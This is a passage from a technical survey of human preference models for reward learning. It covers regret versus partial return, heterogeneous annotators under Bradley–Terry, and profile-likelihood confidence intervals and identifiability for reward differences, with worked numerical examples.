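A model of choice must also specify what people are judging. For behaviour that unfolds over several steps, this is usually assumed to be the return, or total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls it the partial return when people judge only a segment of the behaviour, and proposes regret as an alternative. Regret measures how far the actions in the segment fell short of the best available ones. When chance plays no part, it equals the best total reward attainable from the segment's start, minus the reward collected during the segment, minus the best total attainable from its end.

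Partial return and regret can disagree sharply. Partial return favours a car speeding towards a wall, which has not yet lost any reward, over one that has just escaped a crash with a scrape, which has lost some. Regret favours the car that escaped.

Preferences based on partial return and on regret also differ in whether they identify the optimal action. In one of the paper's counterexamples, an agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble that pays r_win half the time and −10 the other half. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if r_win is 11, which makes it the better choice, but −0.5 if r_win is 9, which makes the safe action better. Judges who compare partial returns without error rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their choices don't show which action is optimal. Judges who compare regret prefer the gamble when r_win is 11, even if they watched it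 lose, and prefer the safe action when r_win is 9, even to a gamble that won.

The counterexample works only if the judges make no mistakes. With logistic noise, people who judge by partial return would prefer the safe outcome to the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if r_win is 11 and once in 8,000 if it is 9. In principle, r_win can then be identified, but only from the frequency of these very rare errors, which is where the noise curves differ most.

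Partial return has a second problem, which noise doesn't fix. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change any preference between segments of equal length, but it can reverse the goal of a task that may end early. For example, an agent that loses 1 point per step hurries to finish, but adding 2 points to each step makes it avoid finishing.

Knox and colleagues prove that if judges compare segments by regret, unlimited comparisons of all segments identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so judges rank the optimal segments highest, which reveals the optimal actions in each state. The proof makes the demanding assumption that judges recognise optimal behaviour when they see it.

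To get evidence from real people, the team asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to compare segments from a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a point or two. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and rewards fitted using regret tended to produce better policies. Because moves in the game had no random outcomes, the experiment doesn't show how people judge a good choice that turns out badly by chance.

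The two models mostly agree when people compare complete answers to a single prompt, because they coincide when both segments start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* about the single-step comparisons used to train most language models, and they expect the choice of preference model to matter more for longer tasks.

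Experiments suggest that developers can partly control how people judge. Showing subjects the regret or partial return of each segment, or training them to judge by one of the two, brought their choices close to those predicted by the chosen preference model. Rewording the question had a smaller and less reliable effect. In a follow-up, training for one of the models did not carry over to a new task, possibly because subjects were tired.

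### Annotators who want different things

A single reward model also assumes that everybody shares one reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) instead model each person's reward as a linear function of known features, with weights that can differ between people. They ask whether comparisons can identify the distribution of these weights in the population, assuming that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model and that an unlimited number of anonymous people make one binary choice each.

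Pooled pairwise comparisons cannot always identify the weights that people place on features. If half the people have weights w and the other half have −w, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features.

The same problem arises when the split is uneven. For any pair of answers, σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so two people with opposite tastes contribute the same expected votes as two indifferent people. Replacing the first two with the second two therefore doesn't change any win rate. Suppose 66% of people put a weight of 2 on each extra hundred words and 34% put a weight of −2. Their choices match those of a population in which 32% put a weight of 2 on each extra hundred words and 68% don't care about length. In both populations, the longer answer wins 62% of the time when it is 100 words longer and 66% of the time when it is 300 words longer.

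A population in which everyone has a weight of 0.49 also gives 62% at 100 words, but 81% at 300. Binary choices can therefore rule out some mixtures if the logistic curve is right. Assuming a small, fixed number of types also helps. Fang and colleagues distinguish strict identifiability, which requires a unique answer at every parameter value apart from relabelling the types, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. An exact half-and-half split between opposite types is this kind of exception.

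Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. Their model has normally distributed rewards that can be correlated, so a person who likes one item may be more likely to like another. With three or more items, infinitely many patterns of correlation predict the same pairwise win rates. For example, when all the items have the same average reward, each item in a pair wins half the time whatever the correlations are.

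A Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices from people with different rewards doesn't estimate their average reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices. With plentiful data, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to an alternative drawn from the dataset's pool.

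They illustrate the difference with three equally large groups judging summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but the fitted reward ranks it first because it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. It wins these comparisons because two groups slightly prefer it and the third group's strong objection counts as only one vote per person. If everyone's k falls to one half, the medium summary wins only 47.6% of the time and comes last. Changing k can therefore change the ranking in a mixed population, whereas with a single type of judge it changes only the scale of the reward.

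The ranking also depends on which alternatives people see. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for groups of respondents to 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

### What richer feedback adds

Asking each person to choose among three responses instead of two restores much of the missing information. If the two populations that looked identical above are shown responses of 100, 200 and 300 words, the middle response wins 12% of the time in the population where people love or hate length, and 26% in the one where most are indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weights if the features vary enough.

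Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove the matching result for correlated rewards and give an algorithm with a bound on how much data it needs. The bound grows with the inverse 24th power of the probability of the rarest ranking, so it can't be used to estimate a realistic sample size. Some developers already collect richer data than they use. For example, OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT but split them into pairs.

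*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) lists three explanations for an even vote: everyone may be choosing at random, half the people may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or nobody may have a preference but the form forced them to choose. Anonymous binary labels can't distinguish these cases. Repeated labels from the same person separate lasting disagreement from noise.

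If people answer the same question twice, one can compare how often a person contradicts themselves with how often two different people disagree. Both rates are 50% if everyone chooses at random. If people are instead split evenly between two firm, opposite preferences, different people still disagree half the time but nobody contradicts themselves. Letting people abstain directly shows how many have no preference. The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their tastes, which fails if people remember their first answer, and the team has tested it only on synthetic data.

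Even two different comparisons labelled by the same person help, because Shirali and colleagues can use them to estimate how much reward differences vary between people and approximately correct towards the average reward. They also consider having every type of person label every pair. In a simulation with three types that differed in their preference for length, an ordinary reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%, but collecting unanimous labels takes many more judgments.

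Another kind of extra data is the strength of a preference. *ResponseRank* infers it from signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Some annotators are quicker than others, so the method ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as the comparisons made by one annotator. It then fits a reward with larger gaps between the two options when the decision was faster. A comparison alone in its group contributes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

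In synthetic tests with simulated response times, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the response times removed the benefit. The ranking of gaps provides evidence about their relative size that doesn't depend on how often judges make mistakes, but it requires faster choices to reflect stronger preferences within each group. This assumption could fail when a response is long and takes time to read.

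### The case for keeping Bradley–Terry

Bradley–Terry is still a sensible default. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the model is wrong, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. If people share one reward, the Borda result of Shirali and colleagues also implies that a sufficiently flexible fit ranks responses correctly under any strictly increasing noise curve, and best-of-N depends only on that ranking.

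*Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) generated choices on three small test problems with various noise distributions and noise levels, then fitted them all assuming Bradley–Terry with a fixed noise level. The estimates were relatively robust to getting the noise distribution and the noise level wrong.

Shen, Wu and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry weights to 100 choices by each of several simulated users. Language models played the users, and their choices had no particular reason to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The team used the weights to blend specialised models for each user. The blends beat an equal-weight blend in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. These figures may slightly overstate how well the Bradley–Terry model works, because the team discarded choices that changed when it swapped the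 order of the two responses.

Kallus finds that refitting the noise curve for every candidate policy can make the objective rough and hard to optimise, so a further method is needed to get around this. Replacing the logistic curve with a normal one would change little, since the reward gaps they imply differ by about 6% at an 88% win rate. The curves differ mainly at win rates of 99% and above, where few datasets have enough upsets to measure a gap under either curve.

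Developers can also check the Bradley–Terry assumption. Under this model, for any three responses A, B and C, the log odds of preferring A to C must equal the log odds of preferring A to B plus the log odds of preferring B to C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) isolates an error term, "triangle-curl", that is zero exactly when the model holds. A larger network can reduce error from limited capacity, but it can't remove this term. The paper proposes estimating triangle-curl from preference data as a diagnostic, but leaves building the estimator to future work.

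## Profile likelihood, step by step

Even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a finite set of choices leaves a range of reward differences that fit almost as well as the best estimate. The Wald interval approximates that range from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. The profile likelihood method instead fixes the reward difference at values progressively further from the best estimate, refitting the other parameters each time to measure how much worse the fit becomes.

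### The algorithm

Choose one quantity, such as a weight or a reward difference. Then:

1. Fit the model and record the maximum log-likelihood.
2. Hold the quantity at a value slightly above its estimate and refit everything else.
3. Record how far the log-likelihood has dropped below the maximum, and double that loss.
4. Keep moving up, starting each refit from the previous solution, until twice the loss passes 3.84. Do the same below the estimate.
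5. Keep every value for which twice the loss is below 3.84. These values form the 95% confidence interval.

Write ψ for the chosen quantity and η for all the other parameters, which statisticians call nuisance parameters. The profile log-likelihood is

PL(ψ) = max over η of ℓ(ψ, η),

and the interval contains every ψ for which 2(ℓ_max − PL(ψ)) is below 3.84. Murphy, Maclaren and Simpson (2024), in *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework*, typically use 20 equally spaced values on each side of the estimate, so one profile takes about 40 refits.

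### Ten comparisons by hand

Suppose response A beats response B in 8 of 10 comparisons. With δ for the reward difference, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(δ) = 8 log σ(δ) + 2 log σ(−δ).

The log-likelihood peaks at δ = log(8/2) = 1.39, where it equals −5.00. At δ = 0 every choice has probability one half, so the log-likelihood is 10 log 0.5 = −6.93. There are no other parameters to refit yet, so the loss in log-likelihood from fixing δ at 0 is the difference between these two values, 1.93.

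The Wald interval replaces this curve with a parabola. The Fisher information is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the parabola for twice the loss is 1.6(δ − 1.39)².

| Reward difference δ | Twice the loss | Parabola |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.47 | 5.69 |
| 0 | 3.85 | 3.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 1.26 |
| 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.96 | 4.17 |
| 3.5 | 4.59 | 7.15 |

The parabola crosses 3.84 at −0.16 and 2.94, the ends of the Wald interval. The true curve crosses at 0.002 and 3.28. The curve is lopsided because only two choices count against a very high value of δ, while eight count against a very low one. The loss grows by almost 2 for each unit δ increases at the far right, and by almost 8 for each unit it decreases at the far left.

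The likelihood interval excludes zero, the value at which A and B have equal rewards, while the other interval includes it. The likelihood interval excludes it only narrowly, since twice the loss at zero is 3.855 and the threshold to three decimal places is 3.841. This isn't strong evidence that A is better, because two equally good responses would produce a split of 8–2 or wider in 11% of sets of ten comparisons, and the threshold is only approximate in samples this small.

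### Where 3.84 comes from

The likelihood ranks parameter values by how well they fit the data, but it doesn't set a cut-off for rejecting them. According to *Aspects of likelihood inference* (2013), the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in 1956 calling a value implausible if the ratio of its likelihood to the maximum is too small. A cut-off of 3.84 for twice the drop in log-likelihood excludes any value whose likelihood is less than the maximum divided by 6.8. Calling the remaining range a 95% interval also requires knowing how often this cut-off would exclude the true value.

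Suppose we hold the quantity at its true value and refit the rest. Wilks (1938) showed in *The Large-Sample Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Testing Composite Hypotheses* that, in large samples, twice the resulting loss in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of quantities held. With one degree of freedom, this is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. A standard normal variable lies more than 1.96 from zero 5% of the time, so the cutoff for a 95% interval is 1.96² = 3.84. The cutoffs for 90% and 99% intervals are 2.71 and 6.63.

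This works because the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola near its peak. Twice the loss in log-likelihood at the true value is therefore roughly the squared estimation error times the information, which equals (error ÷ standard error)². In large samples, error ÷ standard error is approximately standard normal. The profile and Wald intervals therefore agree when there are enough data, but only the profile interval follows the actual curve in smaller samples.

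The theorem has conditions. MIT's *Wilks's Theorem; A Likelihood Ratio Test for Nested Composite Hypotheses* (2015) requires a smooth model whose Fisher information is strictly positive in every direction, so one must first remove redundant parameters such as the free constant in a set of scores. It also notes that Wilks's original proof may not have been rigorous. Herman Chernoff gave another in 1954. (A later section covers reward-model data for which the 95% figure is wrong.)

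### Why everything else must be refitted

Now suppose people also compare B with a third response, C, and B wins 6 of 10. The estimate of B − C is log(6/4) = 0.41, so the estimate of A − C is 1.39 + 0.41 = 1.79. Nobody has compared A with C, so all the evidence about their difference comes from their comparisons with B, whose score is now a nuisance parameter.

To check whether A and C could be equally good, we hold A − C at zero and refit B, because B's score isn't known exactly either. Refitting moves B to 0.41 below the other two, and twice the loss is 3.45, so a tie between A and C remains inside the interval. If we instead left B at its estimated position, 0.41 above C, then A would also sit 0.41 below B, even though A won eight of their ten comparisons. Twice the loss would be 6.70, and we would wrongly rule out a tie.

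The refit sets the derivative with respect to B's score to zero, which makes B's expected number of wins equal its actual number, 2 + 6 = 8. With A and C tied, the refitted model gives B a 40% chance of winning each comparison, or four expected wins each against A and C.

| A − C held at | Refitted A − B | Refitted B − C | Twice the loss | Twice the loss if B stays put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 3.45 | 6.70 |
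| 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| 1.79 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 2.91 | 1.09 | 3.75 | 4.91 |

The profile interval for A − C runs from −0.09 to 4.03. Leaving B at its estimate would give 0.41 to 3.68, which is too narrow because it treats B's score as known. The Fisher information about A's score is 1.6 when B is fixed, but only 0.96 when B is refitted. The Wald interval uses 0.96, so it also accounts for the uncertainty in B, and it runs from −0.21 to 3.79. Its remaining error comes from approximating the profile log-likelihood with a parabola.

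The profile for A − B hasn't changed. Whatever value we give it, we can shift C along with B without worsening the fit, so the ten new comparisons add no information about A − B.

### Several quantities at once

The threshold of 3.84 applies to one quantity at a time. A joint region for A − B and B − C contains every pair of values for which twice the total loss is below 5.99, the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. For three quantities the threshold is 7.81.

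Within that joint region, A − C ranges from −0.55 to 4.70. This is wider than the −0.09 to 4.03 found above because the joint region gives a stronger guarantee. In large samples, 95% of such regions contain the true values of both differences, and when a region does, the ranges read from it for A − B, B − C and A − C all contain their true values. Separate 95% intervals each miss the true value 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of them misses is higher than 5%.

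This protection makes the intervals much wider in large models. For a linear reward with 4,096 features, the joint threshold is about 4,246. Under the parabolic approximation, the intervals are 33 times as wide as those for one quantity at a time. It is better to decide which few reward differences matter and profile those.

### Reading the shape of a profile

Statisticians had used profile likelihood for decades before 2009, when Raue, Kreutz and colleagues turned it into a test of identifiability in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*. They worked on differential-equation models of cells, where an experimenter can measure only some of the molecules. They proposed plotting each parameter's profile and looking at where it crosses the threshold.

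A closed profile rises past the threshold on both sides of the estimate, so the interval is finite and the parameter is identifiable at that confidence level. Both profiles worked out above are closed.

A profile is flat when the other parameters can compensate fully for any change in the profiled one, which is called structural non-identifiability. For example, if accurate responses are always exactly 100 words longer than their inaccurate rivals and win 90 of 100 comparisons, the data give α + λ = log(90/10) = 2.20, where α is the weight on accuracy and λ is the weight on length. If we hold α at 0, 5 or 50, refitting sets λ to 2.20, −2.80 or −47.80, and the model fits equally well each time. Plotting the refitted λ against α gives a straight line with slope −1, which shows that the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Raue and colleagues recommend this plot for finding which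 parameters trade off against one another, but it gives an unambiguous answer only when the compensating values lie along a single curve.

An open profile rises above the threshold on one side and levels off below it on the other. A parameter with such a profile is practically non-identifiable. In the earlier example where the accurate answer won all 12 comparisons, twice the loss is 3.84 at α = 1.75 and keeps falling towards zero as α increases, so the lower bound is 1.75 and there is no upper bound. The next section covers the datasets that produce such profiles.

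Raue and colleagues found all three shapes in a model of how a protein called STAT carries signals into the cell nucleus. Four of its seven parameters had flat profiles because the instruments recorded only relative concentrations. In a simulation, adding one absolute measurement and a measurement of how much of the protein had paired up left only one parameter without a finite interval. The absolute measurement plays the same role as fixing one score to set the zero point of a Bradley–Terry model, except that it adds information, which a convention does not.

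Profiles can also jump when the refit switches from one local optimum to another, as two did in the STAT model. This can't happen with a linear reward, because its log-likelihood is concave. The profile is then concave too, so the parameter values within the confidence threshold always form a single interval.

### Where Fisher information misleads

The rate at which STAT enters the nucleus had an open profile, with an interval that ran from −1.14 upwards without limit on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The Wald interval, which is based on curvature at the peak, ran from −1.14 to 0.15, so its lower end was right but its upper end was an artefact. Raue and colleagues explain that this failure is systematic. If a parameter is structurally identifiable, the curvature at its estimate is positive, and dividing by a positive number always gives a finite standard error. You therefore can't detect practical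 non-identifiability from a Wald interval, even a very wide one.

Wieland and colleagues restated the method in 2021 and defined practical identifiability as having a finite profile-likelihood interval. They compared profile-likelihood and Fisher-information intervals for five parameters, four of them from models in synthetic biology. The Fisher-information interval was too wide for one parameter and too narrow for another. For a third, it was finite although the profile-likelihood interval was unbounded. For a fourth, it was effectively infinite in both directions, which suggested structural non-identifiability, but the profile-likelihood interval was bounded on one side and more data of the same kind would have made it finite. Both methods gave the right diagnosis only for the fifth, a structurally non-identifiable parameter from a toy model.

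These are nonlinear biological models, and a linear reward fitted to many varied comparisons behaves much better. But the logistic curve is also nonlinear and flattens where choices are nearly unanimous, so the parabola is least reliable for the large reward differences that an optimiser will favour.

### Intervals that survive a change of scale

Wald intervals can lead to different conclusions from the same data and model, depending on the scale the analyst uses. For the ten comparisons of A and B, the Wald interval for the reward difference is −0.16 to 2.94. This corresponds to probabilities of 46% to 95% that A wins, so it includes an even contest. If we instead estimate A's probability of winning, p, directly, we get p = 0.8 with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/10) = 0.126. The Wald interval for p is then 55% to 105%, which excludes an even contest and contains impossible values above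 100%.

The likelihood interval is 0.002 to 3.28 on the log-odds scale and 50.1% to 96.4% on the probability scale, and the logistic function converts each endpoint exactly. Changing the scale doesn't change the probability that a value gives to the observed choices, so it doesn't change the loss either. Intervals based on standard errors lack this property because they treat the loss curve as a parabola, and a curve that is a parabola on one scale generally isn't on another.

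Developers can write the same reward model with different scale conventions or network weights. The profile interval for a given reward difference stays the same if both versions cover the same set of functions and the difference has the same definition and units in each.

### Profiling a reward difference

A weight is rarely what a developer wants to know. Kreutz, Raue and Timmer (2012), in *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models*, profile a prediction instead. Let g(w) be any quantity that the model computes from its parameters w. The prediction profile is

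PPL(z) = max of ℓ(w) over all w with g(w) = z.

We fix the prediction at z and find the best-fitting parameters that produce it. The threshold is still 3.84 because we constrain only one quantity, however many parameters that quantity depends on. *Bootstrap Model-Based Constrained Optimization Tests of Indirect Effects* also uses one degree of freedom for a product of three regression coefficients.

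For a reward model, the natural choice of g is the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt, because comparisons can identify it and both best-of-N and KL-penalised training depend on it.

The reward difference between two responses can be identifiable even when the individual parameters are not. In the dataset where the accurate response was always 100 words longer, the profiles of α and λ are both flat. But if a new pair follows the same pattern, its reward difference is α + λ, with a 95% interval of 1.59 to 2.92. If the two new responses are equally long, the reward difference is α alone, and its profile is flat, so the data don't bound it.

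Kreutz and colleagues show something similar in a simulated chain of two chemical reactions, where they measured only the final product. Measurements spread over 100 time units gave finite intervals for the two unmeasured substances. When all the measurements fell within the first 20 units, those intervals had no upper bound, because the data didn't show where the final product would level off.

In the running example with 200 comparisons, the fitted model gives a higher reward to a wholly wrong draft than to an accurate one that is 500 words shorter. The reward difference, accurate minus wrong, is α − 5λ = −0.46. Its profile interval is −2.60 to 1.63, so we can't tell from the data which draft people would prefer. (The Wald interval is almost the same, −2.56 to 1.65, since each weight is estimated from 100 comparisons.) The profile interval is this wide even under the assumption that the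 effect of length stays linear at 500 words.

Combining the separate Wald intervals for α and λ can't give this result. Pairing their extreme values gives an interval of about −3.1 to 2.2, which is too wide because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once in the directions that produce those extremes.

Murphy and colleagues use a method that needs less computation but can give an interval that is too narrow. They compute the prediction at the points already found for each parameter's profile, keeping only points inside the interval, and combine the resulting ranges. In the running example, the profile of α alone gives −1.02 to 0.20 for the reward difference, because λ stays at its estimate. Adding the points from the profile of λ extends the range to −2.51 to 1.54, which is close to the correct interval but still slightly narrow. Murphy and colleagues warn that a range from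 one parameter's profile tends to miss the true value too often, especially when the prediction depends mostly on the other parameters. Combining the ranges makes the method more conservative.

A prediction interval describes only the underlying reward difference between two responses, so the next person asked may still choose the worse one. It also applies to only one pair at a time. Kreutz and colleagues point out that intervals computed from the same data are statistically dependent, so an error in one tends to come with errors in its neighbours.

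### Finding the endpoints directly

The prediction profile requires fitting under a constraint, which ordinary training software may not support. Kreutz and colleagues avoid the constraint by adding an imaginary measurement z of the prediction g(w). They subtract a penalty (z − g(w))²/(2s²) from the log-likelihood, where a smaller s pulls the prediction closer to z, and refit. The new prediction, z′, lies between the original estimate and z. All parameter values that predict z′ incur the same penalty, so the fitted ones must have the highest log-likelihood among them. Their log-likelihood without the penalty is therefore exactly the profile's value at z′. Repeating this for different values of z traces out the curve.

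The interval can be found without computing most of the curve. At an endpoint for one parameter, twice the loss equals 3.84 and the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to every other parameter is zero. In 1988, Venzon and Moolgavkar proposed solving these equations directly. In the three-response example, the endpoints for A − C satisfy two equations, one setting B's expected wins to 8 and the other setting twice the loss to 3.84. The two solutions give A − C values of −0.09 and 4.03.

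Borisov and Metelkin (2020), in *Confidence intervals by constrained optimization*, turn the same problem into two searches over the likelihood region, the set of parameter values for which twice the loss is at most 3.84. They maximise the parameter over this region to find the upper endpoint and minimise it to find the lower one. The searches can move through the region without refitting the other parameters at every step.

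In a test on a five-parameter model of cancer treatment with the drug Taxol, the direct search evaluated the likelihood 886 times for a parameter with a finite interval, compared with 2,000 for the stepwise method. For a parameter with no upper bound, the figures were 1,019 and 13,190. The stepwise method wastes most of its evaluations in the second case following a nearly level profile that never reaches the threshold. The direct search also ran about 100 times faster, but part of that gain may come from the two programs being written in different languages.

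No search can continue to infinity, so Borisov and Metelkin set bounds in advance and call a parameter "practically identifiable within the bounds" if its whole interval lies inside them. For a reward difference, a limit of 10 in either direction is generous, because a difference of 10 implies that the response with the lower reward is chosen only about once in 22,000 choices. The direct search returns only the interval's endpoints, so an analyst can't tell whether the profile was nearly level for most of the way or had a break in it.

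For a linear reward, the direct search is easy. The log-likelihood is concave, so the likelihood region is convex. The reward difference w·d is linear in the weights, so any local optimum within the region is a true endpoint. Each pair of responses needs its own two searches, which can all run in parallel. If the whole neural network is trained, the region may not be convex, and each refit in a stepwise profile requires retraining the network.

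## When the data in hand are too weak

A quantity whose profile is open at the 95% level is practically non-identifiable. The choices in hand don't bound it on at least one side, but more choices of the same kind eventually would.

### What counts as practically non-identifiable

The original definition by Raue and colleagues requires both an open profile and a likelihood with a unique maximum, which would exclude infinite estimates. Wieland and colleagues instead ask whether more measurements of the same kind would make the interval finite. Their version suits reward models better because infinite estimates are common in them.

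Other researchers call any quantity with a wide interval non-identifiable. *Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise* (2025), for example, counts a merely "broad" profile as non-identifiable. But "broad" needs a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on the decision. If the interval for the difference in reward between two drafts has width 2, it shows which draft is better if it runs from 3 to 5, but not if it runs from −1 to 1.

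The strict definition depends on the confidence level. Suppose people press the wrong button in 4% of comparisons, so that even a far better response wins only 96% of the time. If response A beats B in 92 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the reward difference is 3.09. As the difference grows without limit, the predicted win rate rises only from 92% to 96%, and twice the drop in log-likelihood from the best fit levels off at 3.26, which is above the 90% threshold of 2.71 but below the 95% threshold of 3.84. The 90% interval therefore has an upper limit of 5.8, while the 95% interval has none.

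Velluet, Della Noce and Letort (2024), in *Practical Identifiability of Plant Growth Models*, measure this dependence with a risk index, the reciprocal of the highest confidence level at which the interval is still finite. In the button example, the interval stays finite up to a level of 93%, so the index is 1.08. For one parameter in their model of a plant epidemic, the interval was finite only up to 12%, which gives an index of 8.3.

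Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward and no null directions, changing the confidence level moves the finite endpoints of a profile interval but doesn't change which endpoints are finite. If the maximum-likelihood estimate is finite, the log-likelihood falls without limit in every direction, so every profile crosses any threshold on both sides. If a profile is open, twice the loss in log-likelihood shrinks towards zero on the open side, so no threshold gives a finite endpoint there.

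Gontier and Pfister (2020), in *Identifiability of a Binomial Synapse*, rightly object that the verdict also depends on the particular dataset. If the true reward difference is 2 and each study makes ten comparisons, the better response wins all ten in 28% of studies. Those studies give an open interval, and the rest give a closed one. Gontier and Pfister propose averaging over the datasets that a design could produce and asking whether the full model would, on average, beat a simpler one. This is useful for planning a study, but after collecting the choices, a developer needs to know what those particular choices can bound.

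### Unanimous choices

Suppose A beats B in all ten comparisons. The log-likelihood is 10 log σ(δ), where δ is the reward difference. It rises towards zero as δ increases but never reaches it, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. The Fisher information is 10p(1 − p), where p is the predicted win rate. It shrinks to zero as p approaches 1, so the standard error is also infinite and the Wald interval is undefined.

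The likelihood interval still exists. Twice the loss is 20 log(1 + e^(−δ)), which equals 3.84 at δ = 1.55, so the interval runs from 1.55 upwards. In terms of probabilities, A wins at least 82.5% of the time. (The 95% label is generous here, since a difference of 1.55 would still produce ten straight wins in 15% of studies.)

Fitting software rarely reports an infinite estimate. It increases the estimate until the fit improves too little to register, then reports the last value. A routine that stops at δ = 10 would give a standard error of 47 and a Wald interval from −82 to 102. That interval includes zero, even though ten comparisons of two equally good responses would be unanimous only 0.2% of the time.

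*Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) shows this with basketball results. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games by early December 2014. Standard software estimated their ability at −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. A Wald test on those numbers gives no evidence that the teams differ, although the Spurs had won 13 of their 17 games.

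Statisticians call this pattern "separation". For a linear reward, let d be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The data are separated if some direction v in weight space has d·v ≥ 0 for every comparison and d·v > 0 for at least one. Moving the weights along v makes at least one observed choice more probable and none less probable, so the fit keeps improving however far the weights move.

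Separation may affect only some of the weights. If the accurate response wins all 12 equal-length comparisons, while the longer response wins 62 of 100 equal-accuracy comparisons, then the estimate of α is infinite, but the estimate of λ is still 0.49 with its usual interval. The reward difference between an accurate draft and a wrong draft 500 words longer, α − 5λ, has no upper bound because it includes α.

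An infinite estimate can also have the wrong sign. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) considers three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The third response has a 0.27 probability of winning that single comparison. If it does, the fitted model ranks it infinitely far above the first, which is the best response. But the likelihood interval for the third response's reward minus the first's runs from −1.76 to infinity, which includes the true value of −1.

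### When every score is finite

For a table with one score per item, L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that the estimates are finite, apart from the free common constant, if and only if the items cannot be split into two groups such that one group won every comparison against the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, there must be a path along the arrows from any item to any other. This property is called strong connection. Structural identifiability requires only that the graph be connected when we ignore the direction of the arrows.

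Among the four answers in the earlier example, A beat B in 60 of 100 comparisons and C beat D in 80 of 100. If B had beaten C in all eight of their comparisons instead of six, the graph would still be connected, but no arrow would lead from C or D back to A or B. The differences A − B and C − D would keep their finite estimates, but B − C would have a lower bound of 1.30 and no upper bound, and A − C would have a lower bound of about 1.7.

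*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) uses the arrows to sort every pair of items into one of three cases. If arrows lead both ways between two items, the fitted win probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only one way, it is exactly 0 or 1. If they lead neither way, the data do not determine it.

That last result can arise even in a connected graph. If B beats both A and C in ten comparisons out of ten, A and C are both far below B, but the comparisons don't determine which is lower. For any value of A − C, raising B's score without limit brings the loss to zero, so the profile is flat. A flat profile usually indicates structural non-identifiability, but here a few upsets against B would make the estimate of A − C finite. Anyone who sees a flat profile should therefore check for separation before concluding that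 more data of the same kind would be useless.

For a linear reward, a linear program can check for separation by searching for the direction v. This check is conclusive and does not depend on where a fitting routine stopped.

### Features that move together

Correlated features widen an interval without opening it. Suppose the accurate response also tends to be the longer one, with a correlation ρ between the differences in accuracy and in length. Measure each difference in units of its own standard deviation, and suppose p(1 − p) is about the same in every comparison. The Fisher information is then proportional to

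[1 ρ; ρ 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Inverting the matrix gives each weight a variance proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²). Standard errors therefore grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation | Standard errors multiplied by | Comparisons needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 times as many |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 5.3 times |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 50 times |
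| 1 | no finite value | no number is enough |

In the running example, if the features had a correlation of 0.95 and the information about each one stayed the same, the Wald interval for α would widen from 1.39–2.60 to 0.06–3.92. The interval for λ would run from −0.80 to 1.78, so it would be unclear whether people like or dislike length.

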